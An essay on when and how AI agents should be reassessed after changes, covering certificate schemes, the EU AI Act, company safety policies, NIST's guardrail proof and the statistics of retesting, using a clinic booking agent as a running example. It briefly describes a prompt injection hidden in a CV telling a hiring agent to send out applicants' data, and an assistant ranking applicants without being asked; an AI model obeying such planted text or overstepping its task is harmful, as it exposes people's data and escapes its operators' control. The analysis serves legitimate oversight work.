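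Zhou estimates that ten tools with weekly updates would need about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls this negligible because each takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second of computing time. If a person spent half an hour reviewing each update, the reviews would take 260 hours a year. Renewing certificates automatically would avoid this work, but then nobody would authorize the changes. Zhou also suggests approving a range of versions in advance, such as every 2.x version of a search tool. This reduces the alarms by accepting updates that nobody has examined, much as a model alias does.

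#### Checking a component that nobody can inspect

The clinic can't hash a tool's code if the tool runs on a supplier's server. Zhou's certificate then covers only the tool's public description (its name, version and the format of its inputs and outputs), so it can miss a change in the code. It can miss changes to hosted models for a similar reason, because it can record only the name the provider gives the model.

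Zhou's answer resembles the clinic's daily check for silent model changes: replay earlier requests and compare the new outputs with the old. If all *n* replays match, then with confidence 1 − α the share of requests on which the two systems differ is at most

$$\epsilon = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

If 50 replayed requests all get matching replies, we can be 99% confident that replies would differ on no more than about 9% of requests. With 200 matches, that limit falls to about 2%. These limits hold only if the replayed requests are a random sample of what the agent receives.

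Replaying works only if an unchanged model gives roughly the same answer twice. Zhou tested this on nine models by comparing replies character by character, with a score of 1 for identical replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.99 when compared with itself and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.17, while replies from different providers' models averaged 0.11. The measure is crude because one extra word near the start of a reply shifts everything after it. Zhou also set the temperature to zero, which current Claude models no longer support.

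The certificates could also help with peer agents. The pharmacy may not want to tell the clinic which tools its agent has. With a more elaborate kind of digital signature, it could prove that its current tools match its certificate without listing them. Checking this proof takes about 14 milliseconds, which is longer than checking an ordinary signature but shorter than waiting for a model's reply. The clinic would then find out if the pharmacy's tools no longer matched the certificate, but not if its prompt had changed.

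### Voiding the certificate after any change

Companies in regulated industries might prefer a broader rule. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a certificate that contains the agent's permitted actions, the subjects it may deal with, its safety rules, the applicable regulations, its level of independence, and every test scenario and result. A digital signature ties these contents to the model version, the ontology version and a hash of the agent's code, and a change to any of the three voids the certificate. The ontology is a structured description of the industry's concepts and rules, from which software generates the tests.

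Including the ontology is valuable because the rules can change while the agent stays the same. If a law lowers the amount at which a bank must report a cash payment, the agent's old tests check the wrong number. A hash of the agent alone would not change, but under this proposal the certificate lapses when the company updates the ontology.

The rule has the same problem with typos as Zhou's, and its coverage depends on what the company counts as code. The researchers ran an anti-money-laundering agent at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, alongside the normal process without replacing it. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. If the bank kept that name rule in the hashed code, correcting it would void the certificate, as it should. If the name rule were a setting in a database, somebody could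 correct it or break it again without voiding the certificate. Memory and retrieved documents also fall outside the three items unless the company adds them.

Tuan and Sanyal present these as design requirements and did not test them. Their experiment, which compared four ways of writing test scenarios, shows how hard it is to meet another of their requirements, that a certificate's tests cover at least 95% of the applicable rules. The best method covered an average of 48% of a checklist of 125 requirements, using 30 scenarios for each set of 25. More scenarios would presumably cover more of the checklist, but a company that had to repeat the tests after every edit would pay for the extra scenarios each time.

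### Confidence that fades with time

A certificate can also lapse without anyone detecting a change. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes that agents earn the right to handle larger sums by passing tests of whether they follow constraints, resist false information and respond properly to ethical objections. The lowest of the three results determines the agent's tier. After certification, every score shrinks:

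$$R_{\text{eff}}(t)=e^{-\lambda t}\,R$$

*R* is the score on the day of the test, *t* is the time since then and λ is the rate of decay. Baxi gives no value for λ. Suppose it is 0.03 a month, and the clinic's agent scored 0.90 in a tier that requires 0.75. After three months the score counts as 0.82, and shortly after six months it falls below 0.75. The agent then has to pass the test again or drop to a lower tier. A higher initial score stays valid for longer, since an agent that had scored 0.80 would fall below 0.75 after about two months.

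The formula's decay is fastest at first and then slows, although Baxi writes that it starts slowly and accelerates. In the example, the score loses 0.027 in the first month and only 0.013 in the twenty-fourth. A designer who wanted to trust recent certificates fully and old ones very little would need a different curve or an expiry date.

The decaying score makes more sense as a timetable for retesting than as an estimate of safety. It falls even if the agent hasn't changed. A score of 0.75 after six months doesn't mean that the agent follows fewer instructions than before, and nobody has measured such a decline. The reason to lower the score anyway is that a safety claim is also about the agent's surroundings. Attackers publish new tricks, patients start asking about a new drug, and the pharmacy replaces its agent. This reasoning is persuasive for a claim about resisting attacks, but weaker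 for a limit that software enforces, such as the one on the database account. Using a single λ for every claim would therefore mean retesting enforced limits too often or resistance to attacks too seldom.

Baxi adds random audits, which measure the agent instead of assuming a decline. In each period, the chance of an audit is 1 − e^(−μt), where *t* is the time since the last one and μ is higher for agents that handle more money. If μ is 0.05 a month and the draw is monthly, the chance is 5% one month after the last audit and 26% after six months. The chance of at least one audit within those six months is about 65%. Developers can't predict the date, so they have less opportunity to prepare the agent.

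Baxi's registration record includes a hash of the agent's architecture and weights, so a modified model loses its certification at once. A clinic that rents a hosted model doesn't have the weights and would need the provider to supply that hash. The record doesn't mention prompts, tools or memory.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues would leave the decision to an outside body. Their certificate states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the fourth level, the agent works alone but asks for approval before consequential actions. At the fifth, the user can only watch the agent or switch it off.

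To get a certificate, the developer gives an outside body a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent operates at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The outside body then runs its own private tests. The certificate applies to a particular model, set of prompts and set of tools in a particular environment. If the agent or its environment changes, the developer has to repeat the procedure to renew the certificate, though it can be faster for minor updates. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard counts as a change, even if its software is identical, because the user and the agent have new tasks to divide.

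Of the four proposals, only this one distinguishes small changes from large ones, and a human reviewer can recognize when a change only corrects a typo. But the proposal doesn't define "minor", and the developer must first report the change, which was the weak point with MCAS.

In their suggested test, testers first let the agent attempt tasks alone, then gradually add help until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines its level. This measures how much help the agent needs, whereas the certificate is about whether it will ask for approval. If the provider releases a more capable model, the agent may succeed alone and move up a level, even though its instructions still tell it to seek approval. The clinic would need a separate test of whether the agent waits for an answer.

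### Five changes under four certificates

The differences are easiest to see by applying the same changes to the clinic's agent under each proposal.

| Change | Hash of tools | Hash of code, model and rules | Decaying score | Autonomy certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo corrected in a tool's source code | Lapses | Lapses | Stays valid | Renewal, perhaps a quick one |
| New payment tool | Lapses | Lapses, if the code hash covers it | Stays valid | Renewal |
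| New sentence in the instructions | Stays valid | Lapses, if the code hash covers it | Stays valid | Renewal, perhaps a quick one |
| 3,000 more notes in memory | Stays valid | Stays valid | Stays valid | Unclear |
| A year with no change | Lapses on its end date | Lapses at its maximum age | Score falls | Stays valid |

None of the certificates has memory on its list, so none clearly lapses because of the notes. Baxi's random audits could still reveal the problem if the auditors test the agent with its memory loaded, because an audit doesn't depend on anyone knowing what changed.

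The clinic could combine the two approaches. It would keep a separate hash for each tool, each document and the instructions, along with the memory size limits it has tested. Beside each safety claim, it would list the components the claim relies on. Software could block new tools and wider permissions, because those can do the most damage before anyone looks. When an existing tool has a new version, the software could send an alert naming the affected claims and let the agent continue with the old version while someone reviews the change. That works only if the supplier keeps the old version running, which the clinic would have to ask for in the contract if the tool is on the supplier's server.

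## When AI law and company policies require a new assessment

A company can legally ignore a mismatched hash, but the European Union's AI Act will require some companies to reassess an AI system after it changes.

The Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. The clinic's booking agent probably isn't high-risk, but suppose the clinic also buys an agent that ranks applicants for nursing jobs. The company that sells it, which the Act calls the provider, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the agent meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. For hiring systems, the provider does this assessment itself, without an outside body.

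### What counts as a substantial modification

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the definition in Article 3(23). A substantial modification is a change made after the system goes on sale or into use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Under Article 43(4), the duty applies even if the same user keeps using the modified system.

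Providers can therefore avoid some reassessments by planning changes in advance. Article 43(4) also explicitly exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after sale from counting as substantial, if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, except that no authority has to approve the plan for a hiring agent.

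The text doesn't make clear whether an agent "continues to learn" if it saves notes but keeps the same weights. If such an agent does, the provider could state in advance how far its memory may grow.

A new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected, according to the European Commission's general guide to product rules. CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, cites this guide in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). For an agent, it is hard to show which aspects are unaffected.

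A certificate issued by an outside body lasts at most four years for the uses listed in the Act and five for regulated products. The provider can extend it only after a reassessment. The outside body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate if it finds the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't correct the problem in time.

None of these duties applies yet to agents in use in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules will cover systems already on the market only if their designs change significantly after those dates. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A provider that launches a hiring agent for private companies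 in November 2027 could stay outside the rules by not changing its design significantly. This gives the provider a reason not to improve the agent, as makers of older medical devices in Europe already have.

### A new tool, prompt or peer agent

The Act's definition of substantial modification doesn't mention tools, prompts or peer agents. CERRE suggests that official guidance should list the kinds of change that can alter a system's risks, including added tools, new data sources, agent scaffolding and "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities". On that reading, such a change can be a substantial modification even if the model's weights stay the same. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026.

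| Change to the hiring agent | Probable result if the provider did not plan it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| New tool that rates applicants' video recordings | Substantial modification | Whether a broad first assessment already covered it |
| Reworded system prompt | Depends on how the agent's behavior changes | How large an effect has to be |
| Newer model from the supplier | Depends on how its accuracy and other behavior change | Whether "model updates" is a specific enough plan |
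| Another company replaces a peer agent | Probably no trigger | Who is responsible for the combined system |

The new email tool is the clearest case of a substantial modification. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, defines that term in much the same way. Under draft Commission guidance on that law, the question is whether an update creates new routes for attack or makes known risks more likely or more serious. Giving the hiring agent an email tool would do both, because an applicant could hide an instruction in a CV telling the agent to send out other people's applications.

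Prompt edits are harder to classify because the AI Act's test is whether compliance "is affected", with no threshold for how much. CERRE proposes checking whether accuracy, bias or robustness changes significantly. In one of its examples, a company's staff use the vendor's settings page to lower the cut-off for a shortlist, which may change the risks even though nobody has touched the code or training data. A prompt edit can have the same effect, and the provider may have to test the new prompt to find out whether the law requires a new assessment.

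A series of minor updates can also amount to a substantial modification, and CERRE suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks for this. The FDA compares each new version with the one it cleared. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification does not explicitly require this kind of comparison, although its reference to the initial assessment arguably supports it.

The gap is larger when a peer agent changes. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' surgical risk and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first supplier recalibrates its system under a plan it declared in advance, so the change doesn't count as substantial. The second system may then miss patients who are getting worse, because it was validated on the old estimates. Its provider has changed nothing and has no clear trigger for reassessing it.

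The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems, so a provider can be expected to consider peer agents in its first assessment. But it can't test agents that don't exist yet.

General-purpose agents may have no first assessment to compare against. Suppose the clinic gives all its staff an assistant, and someone asks it to fill a vacancy. If the assistant ranks the applicants without being asked to, it is being used in a high-risk area, even though nobody sold it for hiring or set it up for that purpose. CERRE argues that the Act is poorly suited to purposes that emerge from an agent's own behavior.

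Even while an update is being tested, it can be unclear whether the change has already taken effect. CERRE notes that if the hiring agent's provider sends a tenth of real applications to a new version, the trial could count either as research or as deployment of a modified system. The Act's general exemption for research before a product goes on sale doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

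### When the buyer becomes the provider

The clinic could become responsible for the assessment. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a company takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk, changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, or puts its own name on a high-risk system. In the last case, contracts can allocate the duties differently.

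If the clinic added the video tool to the hiring agent, it would probably have to assess the modified agent. The original company would no longer be the provider of that agent, but would have to help the clinic. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. Under the amendments, failing to provide this help can also lead to fines. The original company is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

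According to CERRE, however, the Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider that it has done so. The original provider could then release an update without knowing that the clinic's video tool depends on the old version.

### Triggers in AI developers' own policies

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a rule that requires a review before more people get access to a model. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes this review as required before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and again before release. The model needs a review at these points even if it hasn't changed. Adding a tool for the same group of users would not, by itself, move the model to a new stage.

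Earlier company frameworks based their triggers on capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered agents that substantially advanced the frontier of capability. It also covered significant changes in how OpenAI deployed an existing model, such as major new features, if they meant that the old reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applied. A new harness or tool could therefore count, but OpenAI decided whether the change was significant enough.

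Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It also required one after six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their frameworks, so these thresholds may no longer apply.

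Better scaffolding could count toward the six months of progress in Anthropic's policy, but a single new tool would not set off either numerical trigger. These policies also concern severe risks from the developer's own models and deployments. If the clinic connects its booking agent to a new database, the policies give the model's developer no reason to test the agent again, and the developer probably won't know about the change.

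### Certificates that go stale while the product stays the same

Some certificates expire after a fixed number of years, but most of the triggers described so far depend on someone changing a system or giving more people access to it. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) argues that a security certificate can become worthless even if neither happens. The argument concerns the Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 11, 2027. Under the Act, manufacturers assess a product when they put it on the market and must reassess it only after a substantial modification.

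One requirement, subject to the manufacturer's risk assessment, is that the product have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. Mayoral-Vilches points out that AI agents can now search for flaws quickly and cheaply. An attacker's agent might find a flaw in a camera a week after the camera passes its assessment, but nothing requires a new assessment because the camera hasn't changed. Mayoral-Vilches proposes requiring a new assessment after major changes in attackers' abilities, and replacing the one-time check with continuous testing and defense by AI agents.

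The evidence includes 3,549 pairs of published vulnerabilities and exploits, in which the median time before an exploit appeared fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. Part of that fall may come from how the data were collected. If the years refer to when each flaw became public, the data can include exploits that took years to appear for flaws from 2018, but only quick ones for recent flaws. The data also exclude flaws that nobody has exploited.

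After the first assessment, the Cyber Resilience Act still requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessment up to date, test regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and distribute updates throughout the support period. The certificate is therefore closer to evidence that a company has a working process for fixing vulnerabilities than to a promise that its product will stay secure.

Mayoral-Vilches replies that attackers now move faster than any update schedule. But the paper cites contests in which defending agents patched 54% of vulnerabilities, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28% of cases. Under stricter standards for a successful defense, the difference was no longer statistically significant. These results suggest that manufacturers could better meet their existing duties by using the same tools, without a new kind of certificate.

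The paper's demonstration is also better evidence for faster defense than for new legal triggers. A defending agent cut an attacker's success rate from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robotic lawn mower. This made the robots safer regardless of their certification. Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, whose line of security agents includes the ones in these tests.

The dispute also matters for AI agents because, under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. If the Cyber Resilience Act assessment becomes outdated, so does the AI Act cybersecurity assessment that relies on it.

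### What the NIST proof shows

On June 9, 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that it said supports replacing "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updating. NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev concludes that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt, but the proof establishes a narrower claim.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Take a prompt *x* that a policy blocks, choose a large number *n*, and consider the statement

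$$T(x):\ \text{every program that outputs } x \text{ is longer than } n \text{ bits}$$

There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, *T*(*x*) must be true for infinitely many of them. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of *T*(*x*) for one of these prompts. A program could then search all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a proof, then output the corresponding prompt. The program would need only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount of code, so for large *n* it would be shorter than *n* bits. But *T*(*x*) is the claim that no program this short outputs *x*, so the checker can't prove *T*(*x*) for any blocked prompt when *n* is large.

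The unprovable statement is about the length of computer programs, not about whether a guardrail stops a prompt, and the policy already blocks the prompts used in the proof. The theorem can't by itself show that some harmful prompt always gets through, because it would also apply to a filter that rejected every message.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) uses similar mathematics to reach a more limited conclusion. A formal verification system can't certify every individual case, however much computing power it has, because some cases contain more information than the system can handle. A cautious system could still reject any case it can't certify, but it would also reject some safe ones.

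NIST's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the proof, is that organizations should keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. Vassilev's aim is to make new attacks take more resources than attackers have. Experience with reworded requests and prompt injection is a good reason to follow NIST's advice for any claim that an agent resists manipulation. But the theorem applies equally to the guardrails after each update, so it can't show that updating improves them.

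Monitoring is also a poor replacement for some certificates. Directly testing whether the clinic's database account opens only the logged-in patient's file gives better evidence than waiting to see if data leaks. Each guardrail update also changes the agent's configuration. For example, a stricter filter might start rejecting qualified applicants' CVs, so the hiring agent's provider would need to plan for such updates in its first assessment or check whether each one is a substantial modification.

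### The triggers compared

The dates matter in this comparison because the two EU laws do not yet fully apply and some of the company policies have changed.

| Rule or advice | What counts as a change | Who decides first | What must be redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | The provider, or the company that modifies the system | Conformity assessment, except tests of unaffected aspects |
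| Cyber Resilience Act, mostly from December 2027 | Change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | Usually the manufacturer | Conformity assessment |
| OpenAI's November 2026 rule | Move from research to staff use, or on to release | OpenAI | Review before the move |
| OpenAI's April 2025 framework | Large gain in capability, or deployment change that outdates earlier reports | OpenAI | Assessment of capabilities or safeguards |
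| Anthropic's May 2025 policy | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of better methods | Anthropic | Comprehensive capability assessment |
| Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | Google DeepMind | Capability evaluations |
| NIST's June 2026 advice | Newly found attack | The organization that develops or deploys the system | Guardrails against that attack |

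None of these triggers clearly applies when an agent's memory fills up or another company replaces a peer agent. Article 25(4) of the AI Act partly addresses changes by suppliers. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies whose tools, services or components it uses, and the agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs. The provider of the hiring agent could use that agreement to require notice before a supplier changes its model. It would have no such agreement covering an applicant's own AI agent, which might write to the hiring agent directly and could be running on a different model by the next vacancy.

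## How much retesting a change calls for

None of these triggers specifies how many tests to run, so a team that needs new evidence for a claim about its agent's behavior still has to decide how many to pay for.

One run of each version is too few for a reliable comparison. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that coding agents did better on average with a larger model than with a smaller one, but comparing one run of each would have favored the smaller model 28% of the time. Detecting that difference took about 21 runs, and detecting a difference between two agents that used the same model took roughly 39 to 113.

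### What a clean test proves

Suppose an agent fails in a share *p* of cases. The chance that it gets through *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time is therefore given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. After 300 clean runs, the clinic can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Getting below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs.

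A good agent can easily fail such a test. One that leaks a record in 0.2% of runs has a 45% chance of leaking at least once in 300 runs. A single leak in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the clinic would then need about 475 runs with no more than one leak to support a claim of less than 1%. The clinic should decide before testing whether to allow that leak, because adding runs until the result looks good invalidates the 95% confidence level.

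### No significant difference

Some claims allow for occasional failures, so the team has to find out whether the new version fails more often than the old one. An ordinary significance test assumes that the two versions fail equally often and checks whether the data contradict this, which data from small tests rarely do. Gringras calculates that 500 questions per version give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 5.8 percentage points from a 90% safety score, so smaller drops would often go unnoticed. Kaplan's drift test, which used 35 harmful requests, could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points.

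Medical researchers have often confused a lack of evidence of harm with evidence of no harm. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test had found no significant difference.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The team first chooses a margin Δ, the largest increase in the failure rate that it would accept. It then assumes that the new version is worse by at least that much, and the data have to show otherwise:

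$$H_0:\ p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}\ge\Delta \qquad\qquad H_1:\ p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}<\Delta$$

The new version passes if the upper 95% confidence limit for the increase is below Δ. Suppose the clinic's agent is supposed to pass medical questions to a nurse, and the old version failed to do so in 74 of 1,470 runs, or 5.0%. With a 2-point margin, three possible results for the new version would look like this:

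| New version's failures in 1,470 runs | Increase (points) | Upper limit (points) | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 0.5 | 1.8 | No significant difference | Pass |
| 90 | 1.1 | 2.5 | No significant difference | Inconclusive |
| 130 | 3.8 | 5.3 | Significantly worse | Fail |

With 90 failures, the ordinary test gives no warning even though the new version could be 2.5 points worse. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) recommends "inconclusive" as a separate verdict for agents, so that a team can't pass an update by running too few tests.

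The two tests can also give conflicting results in the other direction. One of Gringras's harnesses was 0.8 points worse than direct calls, a statistically significant difference that was still within the study's 2-point margin.

*Equivalence and noninferiority trials* explains that the margin reflects a judgment about what matters, and that researchers should justify it before the trial. They can't derive it from statistics. The clinic might accept two more mishandled medical questions in every hundred if a nurse reads the conversations later, but it wouldn't accept two more leaked records.

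### The number of runs

For two versions tested on separate sets of messages, the number of runs per version is approximately

$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})+p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{new}})\big]}{\big(\Delta-(p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}})\big)^2}$$

Here α is the chance of passing a version that is worse by exactly the margin, and 1 − β, called the power, is the chance of passing a version with the assumed failure rate *p*<sub>new</sub>. The *z* values come from the bell curve. They are 1.645 for a 5% one-sided error and 0.842 for 80% power. If both versions fail 5% of the time and the margin is 2 points,

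$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 0.095}{0.02^2}\approx 1{,}470$$

With a 5-point margin, about 235 runs per version are enough. The margin is squared, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

The calculation usually assumes that the two versions are equally safe. If the new version is actually 1 point worse, which is still within the 2-point margin, the clinic needs about 6,400 runs per version to have the same chance of passing the update. If it is 1 point better, about 590 are enough. At 80% power, one in five updates that are as safe as the old version won't pass, and reducing that to one in ten takes about 2,030 runs per version.

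Retesting complex agents gets expensive. Bhardwaj estimates $5 to $15 per run, so a suite of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for every change. A sequential test can lower the cost by checking results as they arrive and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this cut the number of runs by 78%. Bhardwaj also proposes free checks on recordings of earlier runs, but recordings made before a change can't show how the changed agent behaves.

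### Reusing test items

A team can also save runs by sending both versions the same messages. Some messages are harder than others, and comparing the versions message by message removes much of that variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this wherever practical. If σ² is the variance of each version's scores and ρ is the correlation between them, the variance of the difference is

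$$\operatorname{Var}(s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{old}})=\sigma_{\text{new}}^2+\sigma_{\text{old}}^2-2\rho\,\sigma_{\text{new}}\sigma_{\text{old}}$$

With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference between the two versions, so about 735 messages would give the same precision as 1,470 without pairing. (Miller's worked example gives the reduction as a third, but the formula gives a half.) At a 5% failure rate, a correlation of 0.5 means that the new version fails on slightly more than half of the messages that the old one failed on.

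Related test items have the opposite effect. Suppose the clinic writes ten versions of each of 100 requests. If results for versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 messages give only about as much information as 270 independent ones. On one reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions per passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. Making up for that would take about nine times as many questions.

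Running the same tasks repeatedly has a similar limit. *Stateful CARS* (2026) tested whether a method of controlling agents made them less useful by more than 10 points. The study had 90 pairs of runs but only 15 different tasks. In four of its six comparisons, the agent failed this non-inferiority test only because the estimate was too imprecise. Two comparisons with the same setup gave 13-point differences in opposite directions.

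### Ten updates in a row

Small losses can still add up. If the clinic compares each update only with the version before it, a 2-point margin would let ten updates raise the failure rate from 5% to 25%.

That is the most the rule allows, but it is unlikely, because an update that is 2 points worse has only a 5% chance of passing. With 1,470 runs per version, an update that raises the failure rate by half a point has about a 57% chance of passing at first. Ten such updates would double the failure rate to 10%.

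Comparing every update with the certified version, as the FDA requires for medical devices, keeps the total allowed loss at 2 points. The clinic can use the certified version's saved replies for these comparisons.

A fixed set of test messages makes these comparisons easier. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically running a frozen set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, the prompts, the retrieval ranking or much of the document collection changes. The clinic would have to add changes to tools, permissions and peer agents, which the paper's list of triggers omits. It would also need some new messages for each retest.

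### Combinations of versions

Suppose the agent has five components that can change separately, such as its prompt, tools, memory rules, documents and model, and each has three versions in use. That makes 3⁵ = 243 configurations. At 235 runs each, testing them all would take more than 57,000 runs.

Software engineers often test a pairwise covering array, a smaller set of configurations in which every two versions of different components appear together at least once. Five components with three versions each form ten pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of versions, so there are 90 combinations to cover. One configuration covers ten of them, so at least nine configurations are necessary. The true minimum is 11, a result that *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) credits to Östergård.

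A pairwise array would include the combination that the two engineers at the clinic missed, when one removed the filter and the other widened the database account's access. It can still miss failures that occur only when three particular versions are combined. There are 270 such triples, and 11 configurations can contain at most 110 of them. Colbourn describes a set of 33 configurations that covers every triple. According to NIST, finding all the errors in most software takes testing combinations of up to six settings, which for five components would mean testing all 243 configurations.

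The method also suits ordinary software better than agents. One run is enough to reveal that two program versions always crash together, but it will probably miss a leak that two agent components together cause in 5% of conversations. The clinic could check all 11 configurations for problems that occur every time, such as a path around the filter, then do repeated runs on the configurations it plans to use.

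### Five changes to the clinic's agent

The following example applies these numbers to the clinic's appointment agent. The clinic has certified four claims.

| Claim | Evidence at certification |
|---|---|
| Access: the agent cannot open another patient's file | The database account blocked 20 direct attempts, covering every route |
| Leaks: fewer than 1% of attempts to extract another patient's details succeed | No leaks in 500 runs |
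| Medical questions: the agent passes them to a nurse, with a failure rate no more than 2 points above the certified 5% | 74 failures in 1,470 runs |
| Consent: the agent changes an appointment without the patient's agreement in fewer than 1% of cases | No failures in 300 runs |

Over the next year, the clinic makes four changes and the pharmacy replaces its agent. The table shows the retesting I would choose. The run counts are for the new version. Where necessary, the clinic compares the new version's replies with saved replies from the certified version.

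| Change | Access | Leaks | Medical questions | Consent | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo corrected in the prompt | Keep | Keep after 60 clean runs | Keep after 235 runs | Keep after 60 clean runs | 355 |
| Refusal rule reworded | Keep | Rerun: 300 | Rerun: 1,470, plus 235 harmless requests | Rerun: 300 | 2,305 |
| Read-only tool added | Keep, and check the new tool's routes | Rerun: 300 | Keep after 235 runs | Keep after 60 clean runs | 595 |
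| Write access to records | Repeat all 20 checks and add 20 for writing | Keep, and add 300 | Keep if the log shows no blocked updates | Keep for appointments, and add 300 for records | 600 |
| New pharmacy agent | Keep | Rerun: 300 joint runs | Keep | Rerun: 300 joint runs | 600 |

Correcting a typo in the prompt doesn't affect the access result, which doesn't depend on the prompt. The other three claims are strictly unresolved, but I would settle for a quick check. Sixty clean runs would rule out a failure rate above about 5%, and 235 medical questions can rule out a rise of 5 points. Neither test shows that the original limits still hold, so the clinic would be assuming that a spelling correction has little effect. That would be unreasonable if the correction changed "now" to "not".

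The refusal rule tells the agent which requests to turn down, so the clinic should repeat the behavioral tests in full. It should also send the agent harmless requests to check for needless refusals. A 5-point margin is enough for this check, since a patient the agent wrongly turns away can phone instead.

The read-only tool shows the agent the day's waiting list so that it can tell patients how long they will wait. The tool can't change anything, but the list contains other patients' names. The agent never had this information in the old leak test, so the 500 clean runs are little evidence of whether it would reveal the names. The clinic needs to test the agent with 300 new messages, including some that ask who is next in line. An engineer should also check directly that the tool can't reach patients' files.

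The agent's records tool has always had an "update" function, but the database account blocked it. An administrator now gives the account write access without changing the prompt or the tool's description. The change could have altered an earlier run only if the agent had tried to update a record. If the log shows no such attempt in the 1,470 runs on medical questions, the results of those runs still hold. The clinic needs new tests for messages that try to make the agent copy details into the wrong record or change a record without permission.

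But 300 clean runs would be too few if the agent could delete an allergy from a patient's file, because they don't rule out a failure rate of almost 1%. The clinic should restrict the account to updating phone numbers and addresses, and test that restriction directly.

The access result still holds after the pharmacy's agent is added. So does the result on medical questions, if every conversation with a patient starts with a fresh context containing no text from the pharmacy. That agent could still press the clinic's agent to reveal details or move an appointment, so the clinic has to test the two together. Each complete exchange between them counts as one run, because the messages within it affect each other.

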